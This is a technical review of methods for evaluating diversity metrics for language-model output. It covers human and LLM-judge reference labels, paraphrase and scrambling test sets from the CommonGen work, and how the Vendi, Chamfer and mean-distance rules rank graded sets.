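The human ratings are a more relevant target than temperature, even though people rated sets whose variety came from temperature. PLDiv's success in predicting temperature is weak evidence that it measures meaning, since distinct-n measures only words and also correlates with temperature, at 0.76 to 0.91. Squaring the lengths gives short links little weight, which may well help when paraphrases lie close together, but the decoding sets were not designed to test this.

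Ba and colleagues also argue from axioms, including one that adding an exact copy of an item must not change diversity. Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, impose the same requirement on a rival metric, which estimates the effective number of points in a cloud at many distance scales. An exact copy has the same embedding as the original and adds nothing to either score. The axiom doesn't cover paraphrases, whose embeddings usually differ slightly, so a metric can satisfy it and still increase when a paraphrase is added.

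## Where the reference labels come from and how far they can be trusted

Tests of this kind depend on their reference labels, the judgements of which set is really more diverse. If a label is wrong, the test counts a correct score as a mistake. Suppose a metric ranks a share $a$ of pairs of sets correctly, the labels are right for a share $b$ of them, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The metric and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

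$$\text{agreement}=ab+(1-a)(1-b)=\tfrac12+2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right)$$

With labels that are 80% correct, a perfect metric agrees with them 80% of the time, and a metric that is right 90% of the time agrees with them 74% of the time, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to six. Related errors in the metric and the labels can instead inflate agreement. If an embedding metric and an LLM judge both score the same paraphrase as a new idea, the mistake counts as a success.

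An experimenter can get labels by building sets whose diversity is known in advance, by asking people, or by asking a language model.

### Labels by construction

In Tevet and Berant's content test, each set's label is the instruction the worker received. Nobody has to judge the finished set, so the label doesn't depend on a rater's idea of diversity. But the worker may not have followed the instruction. Someone with little to say about a Reddit comment may write five replies that make only two distinct points, and the set is still labeled high-diversity.

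Human ratings can expose such cases, but Tevet and Berant also tested the raters against the constructed labels, just as they tested the metrics. Researchers usually treat human judgement as the standard for text quality and accept an automatic metric if it agrees with people, but Tevet and Berant did not assume that people could judge diversity equally well. Where ratings and labels disagree, somebody has to read the sets to find out which is wrong.

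### What human raters can judge

In a pilot study with graduate students, Tevet and Berant found that raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of poor responses. This bias is a particular problem in the decoding test, because a higher temperature makes the responses both more varied and worse. In the main study, they therefore asked each crowdworker to rate the quality of one response and then to ignore quality when rating diversity. Workers also had to write a response of their own first, which ensured they had read the context. The published ratings were all collected with these steps, so they don't show how much of the bias remains.

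Each worker rated a whole set from 1 to 5. Tevet and Berant increased the number of sets and the number of ratings per set until the results were stable, and settled on 200 sets with ten ratings each. At $0.18 per rating, an experiment cost $360.

Tevet and Berant also asked workers to rate the similarity of every pair of responses in a set, then averaged the ratings. A set of five has ten pairs, so this cost $1,120 even at a lower price per rating. On the replies in the decoding test, the pairwise ratings correlated with temperature at 0.74, while ratings of whole sets reached 0.81. Rating whole sets was therefore cheaper and more accurate, at least for recovering the temperature. The comparison covers only one task, and they did not repeat it on the content test. They also limited the pairwise ratings to sets of five to save money, while the decoding sets normally have ten responses. If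 the workers who rated whole sets saw all ten, some of their advantage may come from having more text to judge.

Asking raters specifically about content made little difference to how well their answers correlated with the content label. The correlations were 0.84 for stories, 0.67 for replies and 0.75 for continuations, compared with 0.85, 0.63 and 0.78 for the general question about diversity. People apparently think mostly of content when asked how diverse a set is. Tevet and Berant conclude that raters can't judge separate aspects of diversity effectively, which further weakens the form ratings as evidence that the two classes of set are balanced in form.

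### GPT-4o as the annotator

Human ratings are expensive when a study needs labels for thousands of sets. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, used GPT-4o instead of human raters. In their main task, a model receives a few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park", and writes plausible sentences that contain all of them. GPT-4o then decides which of two sets of four sentences is more diverse.

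At first, the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse set in each pair. They had shuffled the order, so the second set should have been more diverse in about half of the pairs, but GPT-4o picked it in 87.0% of them. At least 37% of its choices must therefore have been wrong. Labels this inaccurate would be nearly useless, and the problem would have gone unnoticed without the shuffling.

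Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score each set from 1 to 5, five times over, and averaged the scores. The set with the higher average counts as more diverse. They also gave GPT-4o eight pairs of sets with human scores as examples. Three linguistically trained annotators had scored 60 sets, and the researchers chose the pairs on which the annotators agreed most. The examples therefore show the model clear cases but offer less guidance on close ones.

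In one published example, the first set has two sentences about a girl watching her father fish and two about a group sitting by a river in the sun. The second set describes four different scenes. GPT-4o gave the first set 3 and the second 4. The ranking is right, although 3 seems generous for two ideas in four sentences. Both sets appear in a single prompt, so their order could still influence the scores. Averaging five runs reduces random variation, but not a consistent preference for one position, unless the order changes between runs.

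The labels don't measure content alone, either. The annotation criteria include "minimal lexical overlap" as well as distinct content, so a set's wording can raise its score. Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as diversity, while Tevet and Berant told their raters to ignore quality. Both instructions are defensible, but a set of five unrelated nonsensical texts could be rated highly diverse under the second and not under the first.

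To check the labels, five linguistically trained people compared 70 pairs of sets and chose the more diverse one directly. On average, GPT-4o agreed with each of them on 80.6% of the pairs. The people did not agree very well among themselves. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the agreement among several raters for chance, was 0.45:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs on which two raters agreed, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If people chose the first and second sets equally often, $P_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.45 means two people agreed on about 73% of the pairs. GPT-4o therefore agreed with individual people more often than they agreed with one another.

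A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If every person is right equally often and their errors are unrelated, 73% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then agree with a given person on only 84% of the pairs, so 80.6% is close to the limit. The calculation is rough, because people with similar training may make similar mistakes, and 70 pairs are a small sample. But it shows that some of the disagreement comes from people's mistakes, so 80% agreement doesn't mean that one label in five is wrong.

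A more serious limitation is that all 70 pairs in the human check contained well-formed sentences, so the check doesn't cover the sets of nonsensical and scrambled sentences that GPT-4o also labeled. The labels for those sets depend heavily on the instruction about nonsense. Before testing any metric, Zhang and colleagues also discarded pairs whose average scores differed by less than 0.5. This removes many doubtful labels, but also the close comparisons on which a metric is most likely to fail.

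### Different solutions to the same problem

In mathematics, all correct solutions to a problem reach the same answer, so comparing answers would show no diversity at all. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, instead compare the strategies behind the solutions, and call variation in these approach-level diversity. By their definition, two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

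- **Mathematical tools**, meaning the techniques used, such as algebra or geometry.
- **Structural definitions**, meaning how the solution sets up the problem, for example by introducing an auxiliary function or by substituting directly.
- **Representational viewpoint**, meaning the perspective taken, such as coordinate geometry or classical geometry without coordinates.

To test whether people can apply this definition, Lee and colleagues used 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They generated solutions with three open models and discarded any with an error in the reasoning. For each problem, they selected two pairs of solutions that they judged to use the same approach and two pairs that they judged to use different approaches. If they couldn't find all four pairs among one model's solutions, they dropped the problem. The resulting 80 pairs are split evenly between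 same and different, but the selection favours problems on which the researchers themselves could see a clear distinction.

Seventeen annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field labelled the pairs without seeing the researchers' own labels. Two annotators labelled each pair independently, and they agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%). With only two possible answers, they would have agreed on about half by guessing, so 80% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

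Agreement was 91% for algebra, but 67% for geometry and for counting problems. These percentages fit a collection with 44 algebra pairs and 36 others. If each subject had contributed a third of the pairs, overall agreement would have been about 75%. Applying the definition depends much more on the annotator's judgment in geometry and counting, where kappa would be only about 0.33.

Lee and colleagues settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves and then compared the final labels with the verdicts of an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The judge agreed with 85.0% of the labels, and was wrong on only two of the 64 pairs on which the annotators agreed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

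| Pairs | Number | Judge agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators gave the same label | 64 | 62 (97%) |
| The annotators disagreed and the researchers decided | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| All | 80 | 68 (85%) |

The judge is therefore very reliable on clear cases but no better than chance on disputed ones. Sixteen pairs are too few to show that it is worse than chance. It is also doubtful that the judge's disagreements with the final labels on these pairs are errors, since two educated people had already disagreed about the same solutions. Lee and colleagues describe the judge's 85% agreement with the final labels as comparable to the 80% agreement between individual annotators, but the two figures measure different things.

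To make this check more independent, they developed the judge's prompt on a separate set of problems with its own labels and used the 80 pairs only for the final evaluation. With early versions of the prompt, the judge split solutions too readily, treating a change of notation or an extra verification step as a new approach. In the final version, they listed such differences as irrelevant and instructed the judge to merge solutions whenever the distinction was unclear.

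In use, however, the judge has a harder task than comparing two solutions. It sorts up to 64 solutions to a problem into groups, in batches of at most eight. It then compares one representative from each group and merges the groups whose representatives match. If a group from the first round mixes two approaches, the second round can't separate them, because it compares only the representatives. The agreement figures for pairs don't measure this kind of error.

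Lee and colleagues also repeated the steps that depend on the judge with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and report that all their conclusions hold. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of GPT-5.2. But the counts still vary between judges. When they later used an open Qwen model as a judge, it found an average of 2.03 approaches among 16 solutions from an untrained model, where GPT-5.2 found 2.30. Two sets of solutions therefore need to be compared using the same judge. Using a second judge also doesn't test whether the definition itself is the right one.

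### The line between same and different is a choice

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to decide whether two solutions follow different strategies. Much of their prompt resembles the definition above; for example, it lists algebraic and geometric methods as different. But they also told GPT-4o to answer "different" when two solutions share a general approach and "differ meaningfully in specific intermediate steps or manipulations crucial to the solution". Lee and colleagues give nearly the opposite instruction for groups with the same tool, structure and viewpoint: "merge them, even if their step-by-step procedures look different".

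A small invented problem shows the effect. For which value of $c$ does the line $y=2x+c$ touch the parabola $y=x^2$ at exactly one point? The answer is $c=-1$, and one can reach it in several ways:

| Solution | Method |
|---|---|
| A | Eliminate $y$ to get $x^2-2x-c=0$, then set the discriminant, $4+4c$, to zero |
| B | Eliminate $x$ to get $y^2-(2c+4)y+c^2=0$, then set the discriminant, $16c+16$, to zero |
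| C | Set the slope of the parabola, $2x$, equal to 2, which gives the point $(1,1)$ |

Solution C uses calculus and counts as different from the others under both prompts. A and B use the same idea, that a line touches the curve when a quadratic equation has one solution, but they apply it to different equations. A judge using Lee and colleagues' prompt should group A and B together and count two approaches. Rahman and colleagues' prompt allows a count of three, because the choice of variable to eliminate changes every later step.

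Neither count is wrong. B adds little to A if the goal is for a model to explore new strategies, though it might be quite useful for checking A for algebra mistakes. But a metric that treats A and B as the same would look accurate against one set of labels and insensitive against the other.

The choice also affects what we can conclude from a result. Rahman and colleagues found that, when trained on eight mathematics problems, Meta's Llama models kept more diverse solutions than Alibaba's Qwen models but improved less on new problems. They conclude that diversity alone doesn't predict whether a model will generalise. However, some of the diversity their judge found in Llama's solutions may come from different manipulations within one strategy, so the result doesn't show that diversity between strategies is uninformative. The paper's agreement figures don't settle this, because they are for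 a separate judge that rates whether the reasoning supports the answer.

NoveltyBench's labels instead depend on whether a second response would benefit the user. A, B and C might all be equivalent for a user who only wants the value of $c$, while a student could benefit from all three. The benchmark's classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, but on only 100 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 86%.

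Other researchers now use this classifier to measure diversity in new settings. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made models reason in one of 15 languages before answering in English. They sampled 15 answers to each question, grouped them with the classifier and divided the number of groups by 15. For Qwen3-8B on NoveltyBench questions, the score rose from 28.6% (about 4.3 different answers per question) after reasoning in English to an average of 36.0% (about 5.4) after reasoning in other languages.

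The grouping procedure can magnify the classifier's errors. Xu and Zhang compare each answer with all the earlier ones and add it to an existing group if it matches any answer there. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 10% of different pairs as the same, and its errors are independent. A new idea that follows 14 copies of an old one would then have a 77% chance of ending up in the old group, since $1-0.9^{14}\approx0.77$. Real errors on near copies are probably correlated, which would make the risk smaller. NoveltyBench's own procedure, which compares the answer with one random member of each group, would make only one comparison here.

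The classifier's errors need not affect a comparison between languages if they are equally common in both conditions. But a model that has just reasoned in Hebrew may phrase its English answer differently, and measured diversity would then be higher if the classifier counts unfamiliar phrasing as a new answer. Xu and Zhang also found lower similarity between embeddings, but phrasing can affect embeddings too. Human labels for a sample of pairs from each language would show whether the classifier makes the same errors in both conditions.

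## Sets made by machine paraphrase and by scrambling

Tevet and Berant paid people to write every sentence of their content test. Zhang and colleagues used language models and simple scripts to produce their sets, and GPT-4o to label them by diversity. They worked with CommonGen, the task of writing plausible sentences that contain a few given words. For each of the 1,497 word lists in its test set, they made one ordinary set of four sentences and six edited versions, then used these sets to compare twelve diversity metrics.

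### Seven versions of each set

A generator model writes four sentences, A, B, C and D, which form the default set. In three versions, the model's own rewordings, each marked with an asterisk, replace some of these sentences. In the other three, the text no longer makes sense.

| Version | Sentences | What the edit should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A, B, C, D | (no edit) |
| Para-1 | A, A\*, B, C | The meaning of A and the required words |
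| Para-2 | A, A\*, B, B\* | The meanings of A and B and the required words |
| Para-3 | A, A\*, A\*\*, B | The meaning of A and the required words |
| Nonsensical | Four new absurd sentences | Correct grammar and the required words |
| Shuffled nouns | A, B, C, D with the nouns and pronouns of each sentence swapped around | The words of each sentence and its grammatical frame |
| Shuffled words | A, B, C, D with all the words of each sentence in random order | The words of each sentence |

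Given the words "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch", GPT-4-turbo wrote "I throw the frisbee and the dog tries to catch it." Its paraphrase was "The frisbee is thrown by me, and the dog attempts to catch it." Shuffling the nouns gave "dog throw the it and the frisbee tries to catch I", and in one of the nonsensical sentences the frisbee throws the dog.

Shuffling all the words in each sentence changes only their order, so Distinct-1 can't change. Distinct-4 rises on average from 93.0% to 99.9%, because the shuffle breaks up phrases that the sentences share. A metric based on phrases therefore gives scrambled text a higher diversity score.

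The paraphrase versions are less exact. They should contain three messages (Para-1) or two (Para-2 and Para-3), compared with four in the default set, but a default set doesn't always contain four. All four default sentences about the frisbee describe someone throwing it and a dog catching it or trying to, so replacing two of them with paraphrases removes very little content. Treating the version as the label would be risky, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings of the finished sets instead.

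### Twelve metrics on well-formed and corrupted text

Each test pair consists of two sets for the same word list, either both well-formed (default or paraphrased) or both corrupted. A metric is right if it ranks the two sets in the same order as GPT-4o does, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Seven of the metrics use only words. They include entropy-2, which measures how evenly a text uses its different word pairs. The other five use sentence embeddings from SimCSE, a 2021 model. One is the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour in the set. The Vendi Score appears with n-grams and with embeddings, each at three values of a parameter called the order. A higher order gives more weight to the dominant group of similar sentences.

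The table shows percent accuracy on the sets that GPT-4-turbo generated. Removing pairs with close ratings left 1,414 pairs. The figures for all pairs have a margin of error of two to three points.

| Metric | All pairs | Well-formed | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 48.4 | 73.5 | 27.6 |
| Self-BLEU-4 | 49.0 | 72.0 | 30.0 |
| Vendi, n-grams, order 0.5 | 49.2 | 73.7 | 28.8 |
| Vendi, n-grams, order 1 | 49.0 | 73.4 | 28.8 |
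| Vendi, n-grams, order ∞ | 47.5 | 71.0 | 27.8 |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 65.9 |
| Entropy-2 | 62.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| Chamfer distance | 80.6 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| Mean cosine distance | 76.9 | 72.3 | 80.7 |
| Vendi, embeddings, order 0.5 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Vendi, embeddings, order 1 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Vendi, embeddings, order ∞ | 76.0 | 71.2 | 80.7 |

In the first column, embeddings win easily. Self-BLEU-3 does no better than a coin toss, while the embedding version of the Vendi Score reaches 80.7%. But most of that gap comes from corrupted text. If $p$ is the share of well-formed pairs, Self-BLEU-3's overall accuracy must satisfy $48.4=73.5p+27.6(1-p)$, which gives $p\approx0.45$. The gap of 32.3 points between the two metrics then splits as follows:

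$$\underbrace{0.45\times(80.2-73.5)}_{\text{well-formed: about 3}}+\underbrace{0.55\times(81.1-27.6)}_{\text{corrupted: about 29}}\approx 32$$

About nine tenths of the advantage therefore comes from sets that no one would want a model to produce. Results for the other two generators are similar. On well-formed sets from Qwen2.5-14B, the same Vendi Score is right 72.3% of the time and Self-BLEU-3 68.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 76.9% and 66.6%, a larger difference. Corrupted text accounts for about three quarters of the overall gap there.

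Embeddings alone aren't enough, either. On well-formed GPT-4-turbo sets, the mean cosine distance scores 72.3%, slightly below Self-BLEU-3. The Chamfer distance and the order-0.5 Vendi Score use the same embeddings and reach 80.2%, so part of their advantage must come from how they combine the distances.

Self-BLEU does fairly well here partly because the machine paraphrases vary little in wording. In the frisbee example for Para-3, two rewordings of one sentence both contain the phrase "is thrown by me", and Self-BLEU detects such repetition. It fails when the rewordings vary more. In a published pair of sets about a couple walking a dog in the park, one set gives four versions of the couple's regular walk, while the other includes a walk without the dog. Self-BLEU-3, inverted so that higher means more diverse, gives the first set 0.59 and the more varied second set 0.49. The order-0.5 Vendi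 Score ranks them correctly, at 1.92 and 2.69.

### Ordinary output from two other tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested the metrics on sets that models produced for two other tasks, without paraphrasing or scrambling. In ComVE, the model explains why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" is absurd. In DimonGen, it writes sentences that relate two given concepts.

The advantage of embedding metrics disappears on ComVE. Self-BLEU-3 matches GPT-4o on 77.3% of pairs and the best embedding metric on 77.4%, each with a margin of error of almost three points. Embedding metrics have a modest advantage on DimonGen, where they score 66.6% to 67.8% and word-based metrics score 58.8% to 62.2%. The confidence intervals of the best metric of each type overlap slightly.

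A published ComVE example suggests why counting words is often enough to measure diversity. The statement is about driving a car to space. In the set that GPT-4o rated 2 out of 5, all three explanations say this is not currently possible, in nearly the same words. The set it rated 5 also mentions specialised vehicles and danger. When a model repeats an idea without being asked to reword it, it tends to repeat the phrasing too. Researchers comparing models on output like this may therefore lose little by using Self-BLEU, but this result doesn't show that Self-BLEU works for a model that has a reason to vary its wording.

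### What scrambling and nonsense do to the scores

Random errors can't explain Self-BLEU-3's accuracy of 27.6% on corrupted text, where it usually ranks a pair in the opposite order to GPT-4o. The average scores for GPT-4-turbo's sets may explain why. The last row gives the share of sentences that GPT-4o judged at least as good as a human-written one.

| Average, in percent | Default | Para-3 | Nonsensical | Shuffled nouns | Shuffled words |
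|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3, inverted | 79.5 | 63.3 | 81.0 | 89.1 | 96.8 |
| Mean cosine distance | 26.8 | 17.5 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 27.6 |
| At least as good as a human sentence | 58.7 | 38.5 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.3 |

Self-BLEU-3 scores shuffled words highest and, among the corrupted sets, nonsense lowest, while mean cosine distance does the reverse. The embedding metrics agree with GPT-4o on about 81% of these pairs, so GPT-4o probably rated the nonsensical sets as more diverse than the shuffled ones. That would be defensible, because the nonsensical sentences about the frisbee describe four different absurd events, including a party and a midnight gathering of dogs, while the shuffled sentences are scrambled versions of one scene.

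Distinct-4 doesn't fit this explanation, because it also has its highest averages on shuffled text yet agrees with GPT-4o on 66% of corrupted pairs. The researchers may have computed it differently. Entropy-2, which they group with distinct-4 as a corpus-level metric, averages more than 9. Four sentences of 13 words contain only about 50 word pairs, which have an entropy of at most 5.6 bits, so the published entropy-2 averages must come from many sets pooled together. It is unclear how either metric ranked individual pairs, so their accuracies deserve less weight than those of the other metrics.

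The accuracy of embedding metrics on corrupted text is also less robust than the first table suggests. Zhang and colleagues repeated the corruption experiment with 1,936 pairs on ComVE, starting from sets written by Qwen2.5-14B. Every metric scored below 39%, with Self-BLEU-3 at 21.7% and the best embedding metric at 38.8%. Even the best score is well below chance, so embedding metrics also ranked most of these pairs in the opposite order to GPT-4o. The researchers present the results as further evidence against word-based metrics, which did do worse than embedding metrics.

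Humans checked the labels only for well-formed sets, so it is hard to say whether the metrics or the labels were at fault. Because of the instruction GPT-4o was given about nonsense, its choice between two senseless sets may depend on which one makes slightly more sense, and a metric that measures only variety can't reproduce that choice. The results for well-formed text are therefore the better guide to how well these metrics track content.

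### A separate check on quality

The averages show that bad text can get a high embedding-based score. Replacing ordinary sentences with nonsense raises the mean cosine distance by 15.2 points, while replacing the default set with Para-3, which should remove half of the messages, lowers it by only 9.3. Shuffling adds two points or less.

One embedding metric, the order-0.5 Vendi Score, seems to be an exception because it falls from 2.67 on default sets to 2.59 on nonsense. But the published order-1 score on the same nonsense is 2.63. The Vendi Score of a given set can't rise as the order rises, so at least one of the two nonsense scores must be wrong.

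Four unrelated nonsense sentences do differ in content, so their higher diversity score isn't necessarily wrong. A better embedding model might well give them a high score too. But the score doesn't measure the quality of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity should not be evaluated without considering quality, and the survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) gives the same advice because more diversity may reduce clarity.

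The problem also occurs in the output of ordinary trained models. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CommonGen's human-written sentences and then tested it on other tasks. Quality here is the share of outputs that GPT-4o judged at least as good as a human reference.

| Task | Mean cosine distance, before → after | Quality, before → after |
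|---|---|---|
| ComVE explanations | 29.8 → 44.9 | 75.3 → 41.7 |
| Hypotheses that explain an event | 24.2 → 35.3 | 54.6 → 25.9 |
| Story endings | 38.8 → 54.1 | 87.2 → 43.0 |

The researchers found many invented details and violations of common sense in the output, though someone who looked only at the diversity column would conclude that the training had worked very well.

They filtered their own training data for quality before selecting for diversity. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each candidate sentence for plausibility from 1 to 10, and they discarded those below 4. The order matters because one bad sentence can dominate the diversity score of a small set. Suppose three sensible sentences are all 0.2 apart and a nonsensical fourth is 0.6 from each. The mean distance is 0.4 with the fourth sentence and 0.2 without it. The set's average quality score would still look acceptable, since three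 of the four sentences are fine.

The 2026 paper also makes the most direct reuse of the metric comparison. It adopts mean cosine distance as its main diversity metric "because of its reliability", although that metric was no better than Self-BLEU-3 on well-formed GPT-4-turbo sets. It also uses distances from the same embedding model to select the training sentences and to evaluate the trained models. Some of the reported gain in diversity could therefore reflect features peculiar to that embedding model. A metric not used in the selection would be a stronger test.

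A quality check is still needed with an LLM judge, because poor text can lower its diversity ratings instead of raising them. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) raised the sampling temperature until the output became unintelligible and had a small GPT-4o model rate the diversity of the responses. The judge often rated low-quality responses as less diverse in content, perspective and even surface form. If a study compares well-formed sets with poor ones, an embedding metric and a judge may therefore disagree because of differences in quality rather than variety. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by pairing well-formed sets only with each other.

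### Machine paraphrases compared with human ones

Automatic construction makes large tests practical. Seven versions of 1,497 sets from each of three generators come to more than 31,000 sets, about five times the size of McDiv, and anyone can repeat the procedure with a new model or task. Automatic construction also removes one of McDiv's accidental differences, because Zhang and colleagues picked the sentences to reword at random instead of letting the writer choose.

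The paraphrased sets still differ from the default sets in other ways. Para-3 sentences by GPT-4-turbo average 14.4 words, compared with 12.9 in the default sets, and the share that contain all the required words falls from 86.5% to 75.1%, despite an instruction in the prompt to keep them. The 75.1% figure may exaggerate the loss, because the check evidently depends on word order: measured coverage falls to 79.6% when the words are shuffled, although shuffling can't remove a word. The share of sentences judged at least as good as human ones also drops, from 58.7% to 38.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this evaluation implicitly rewards diversity. A simpler explanation is that sentences such as "The frisbee is eagerly caught by the dog" are awkward. Sets with more paraphrases therefore have longer and clumsier sentences, and a metric sensitive to either property could tell the sets apart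 without measuring their content.

The paraphrases may also change the meaning. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve it, but also suggests changing the tense, for example from past to future. "The dog caught the frisbee" and "The dog will catch the frisbee" mean different things. The published quality checks measure whether sentences contain the required words and whether they are preferred over human sentences, and neither check would detect such a change.

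Evidence from other kinds of text gives a rough idea of the risk. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) had two models judge whether 250 paraphrases Claude had written of social media profiles kept the original meaning. GPT-4.1 found six failures and Gemini 2.0 Flash about twenty, so the rate depends on the judge, but the average was 5.2%. At that average, roughly one in ten of the sets with two paraphrases would contain one whose meaning had changed.

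Changing active sentences to passive, another method that the CommonGen prompt suggests, is apparently harder for models than it looks. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. Quality was inconsistent, and when asked to change the voice, the models often added unintended synonyms, deleted relevant content or left the voice unchanged. Automatic filters didn't solve the problem, since their agreement with the human annotations (F1 score, out of 100) was 91 for changes to a formal style but only 54 for changes of voice.

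GPT-4o's labels offer some protection against drift in meaning, because GPT-4o rates the finished set and may detect when a paraphrase has changed the meaning. But any mistake that GPT-4o shares with a metric still makes the metric look better. Researchers could tell these errors apart by having people rate a sample of default and paraphrased sets and judge separately whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning.

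Machine paraphrases can also show how far apart an embedding model places texts that mean the same thing. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) used them to set a threshold for discarding redundant samples of text from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 wrote 50 paraphrases of each original premise, and the paper computed the cosine similarity of all 1,225 pairs of paraphrases for each premise. Only 5% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.8124, so the paper kept a new sample only if its similarity to all the earlier ones was below that value.

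Their conclusion that at most 5% of the accepted samples are redundant doesn't follow. The threshold lets through about 5% of paraphrases, but the share of paraphrases among the accepted samples also depends on how many the model produces. Suppose that 80 of 100 new samples are paraphrases of one earlier text and the other 20 are new ideas that all pass. About four of the paraphrases also pass, so four of the 24 accepted samples, or 17%, are redundant. The threshold will also be too low if some of the 50 paraphrased versions changed the meaning, because their lower similarities pull it down. The filter then discards some samples that really are different.

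## Graded sets, and how the rule for combining distances changes the score

In ordinary model output, many metrics can distinguish a set of responses that repeats one idea from a set with several. Distinguishing three ideas from two is harder, but researchers need to do this to find out whether a new model or training method has added anything. The result depends partly on the similarity model, which determines the distance between each pair of responses, and partly on the combining rule, which turns those distances into one score. Even when every distance is correct, different combining rules can rank the same two sets differently.

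### Four sentences with error-free distances

Suppose a similarity model always puts paraphrases at distance 0 and different ideas at distance 1. The table shows how three rules for combining distances would then score a set with four ideas and the three paraphrased versions that Zhang and colleagues built for CommonGen. Asterisks mark rewordings, and the last row gives the number of ideas.

| Rule | A, B, C, D | A, A\*, B, C | A, A\*, B, B\* | A, A\*, A\*\*, B |
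|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Vendi Score | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Chamfer distance | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Distinct ideas | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the set with three versions of A and one sentence expressing B, three of the six pairs are paraphrases, so the mean distance is 3/6. The Vendi Score treats the two ideas as species with shares of 3/4 and 1/4, and the exponential of their entropy is 1.75. The Chamfer distance averages each sentence's distance to its nearest neighbour, which gives 1/4 because only B has no paraphrase in the set.

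The Chamfer distance gives its lowest score, 0, to the set A, A\*, B, B\*, because every sentence has another at distance 0. Four versions of a single idea would also score 0, so the metric doesn't distinguish two ideas from one when each appears at least twice.

Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score are both higher for the even split of two ideas than for the uneven one, while a plain count is the same for both. Either approach is defensible, because someone who reads all four sentences gets two ideas from either set, but someone who reads one random sentence from the uneven set will get idea A three times out of four.

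The order of the Vendi Score controls how much an uneven split lowers the score. At order 0.5, the three paraphrased sets score 2.91, 2.00 and 1.87, close to the number of ideas in each set. At infinite order, the score is one divided by the share of the largest group. The set with three ideas and the evenly split set with two both score 2 at that order, because the largest group makes up half of each.

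Mean pairwise distance has a different weakness. In a large set that is evenly divided among $g$ ideas, it is approximately

$$1-\frac{1}{g}$$

Going from one idea to two raises the score by 0.50, from two to three by 0.17, and from three to four by 0.08. Errors in the distances that are too small to hide the first increase may easily hide the last. The Vendi Score rises by 1 each time, but this doesn't necessarily make its rankings better, because errors in the distances can also change it by more.

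Ideas also differ in how far apart they are. A set of two ideas at distance 1, each appearing twice, has a mean pairwise distance of 0.67. A set of four different ideas, all 0.6 apart, has a mean of only 0.60, so the set with half as many ideas scores higher. The Vendi Score reverses this ranking, giving 2.00 to the set of two ideas and 3.26 to the set of four.

### The same sets with real embeddings

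Zhang and colleagues published average scores for the sets GPT-4-turbo wrote. The first four rows below use the same sentence embeddings. The two distances and distinct-4 are in percent.

| Metric | A, B, C, D | A, A\*, B, C | A, A\*, B, B\* | A, A\*, A\*\*, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance | 20.09 | 12.44 | 3.09 | 9.54 |
| Mean cosine distance | 26.81 | 22.04 | 20.03 | 17.50 |
| Vendi, embeddings, order 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.35 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
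| Vendi, embeddings, order 1 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| Distinct-4 | 93.04 | 90.60 | 90.93 | 89.90 |
| Entropy-2 | 9.52 | 9.42 | 9.60 | 9.66 |

The measured Chamfer distances follow the pattern of the error-free example, falling to 3.09 and then rising to 9.54. On the same embeddings, the Chamfer distance ranks the uneven split of two ideas as more diverse than the even one, mean cosine distance ranks it as less diverse, and the order-0.5 Vendi Score scores them equally.

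The embedding model itself separates paraphrases from other sentences well. When every sentence has a paraphrase in the set, a sentence's nearest neighbour is usually its paraphrase, so 3.09 is roughly the distance between the two. Two sentences from the original set are 26.81 apart on average, about nine times as far. The disagreement over the last two columns therefore comes mainly from the rules for combining distances.

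According to the paper's text, all metrics show diversity falling with more paraphrasing, but its own averages for the Chamfer distance and entropy-2 rise. The rise in the Chamfer distance follows from its formula. The rise in entropy-2, which is calculated only from word pairs, is a more serious failure. Its average goes from 9.42 to 9.60 to 9.66 as the sets contain more paraphrases, and ends above the score for the original sets. One likely reason is that the paraphrases are longer and add new words.

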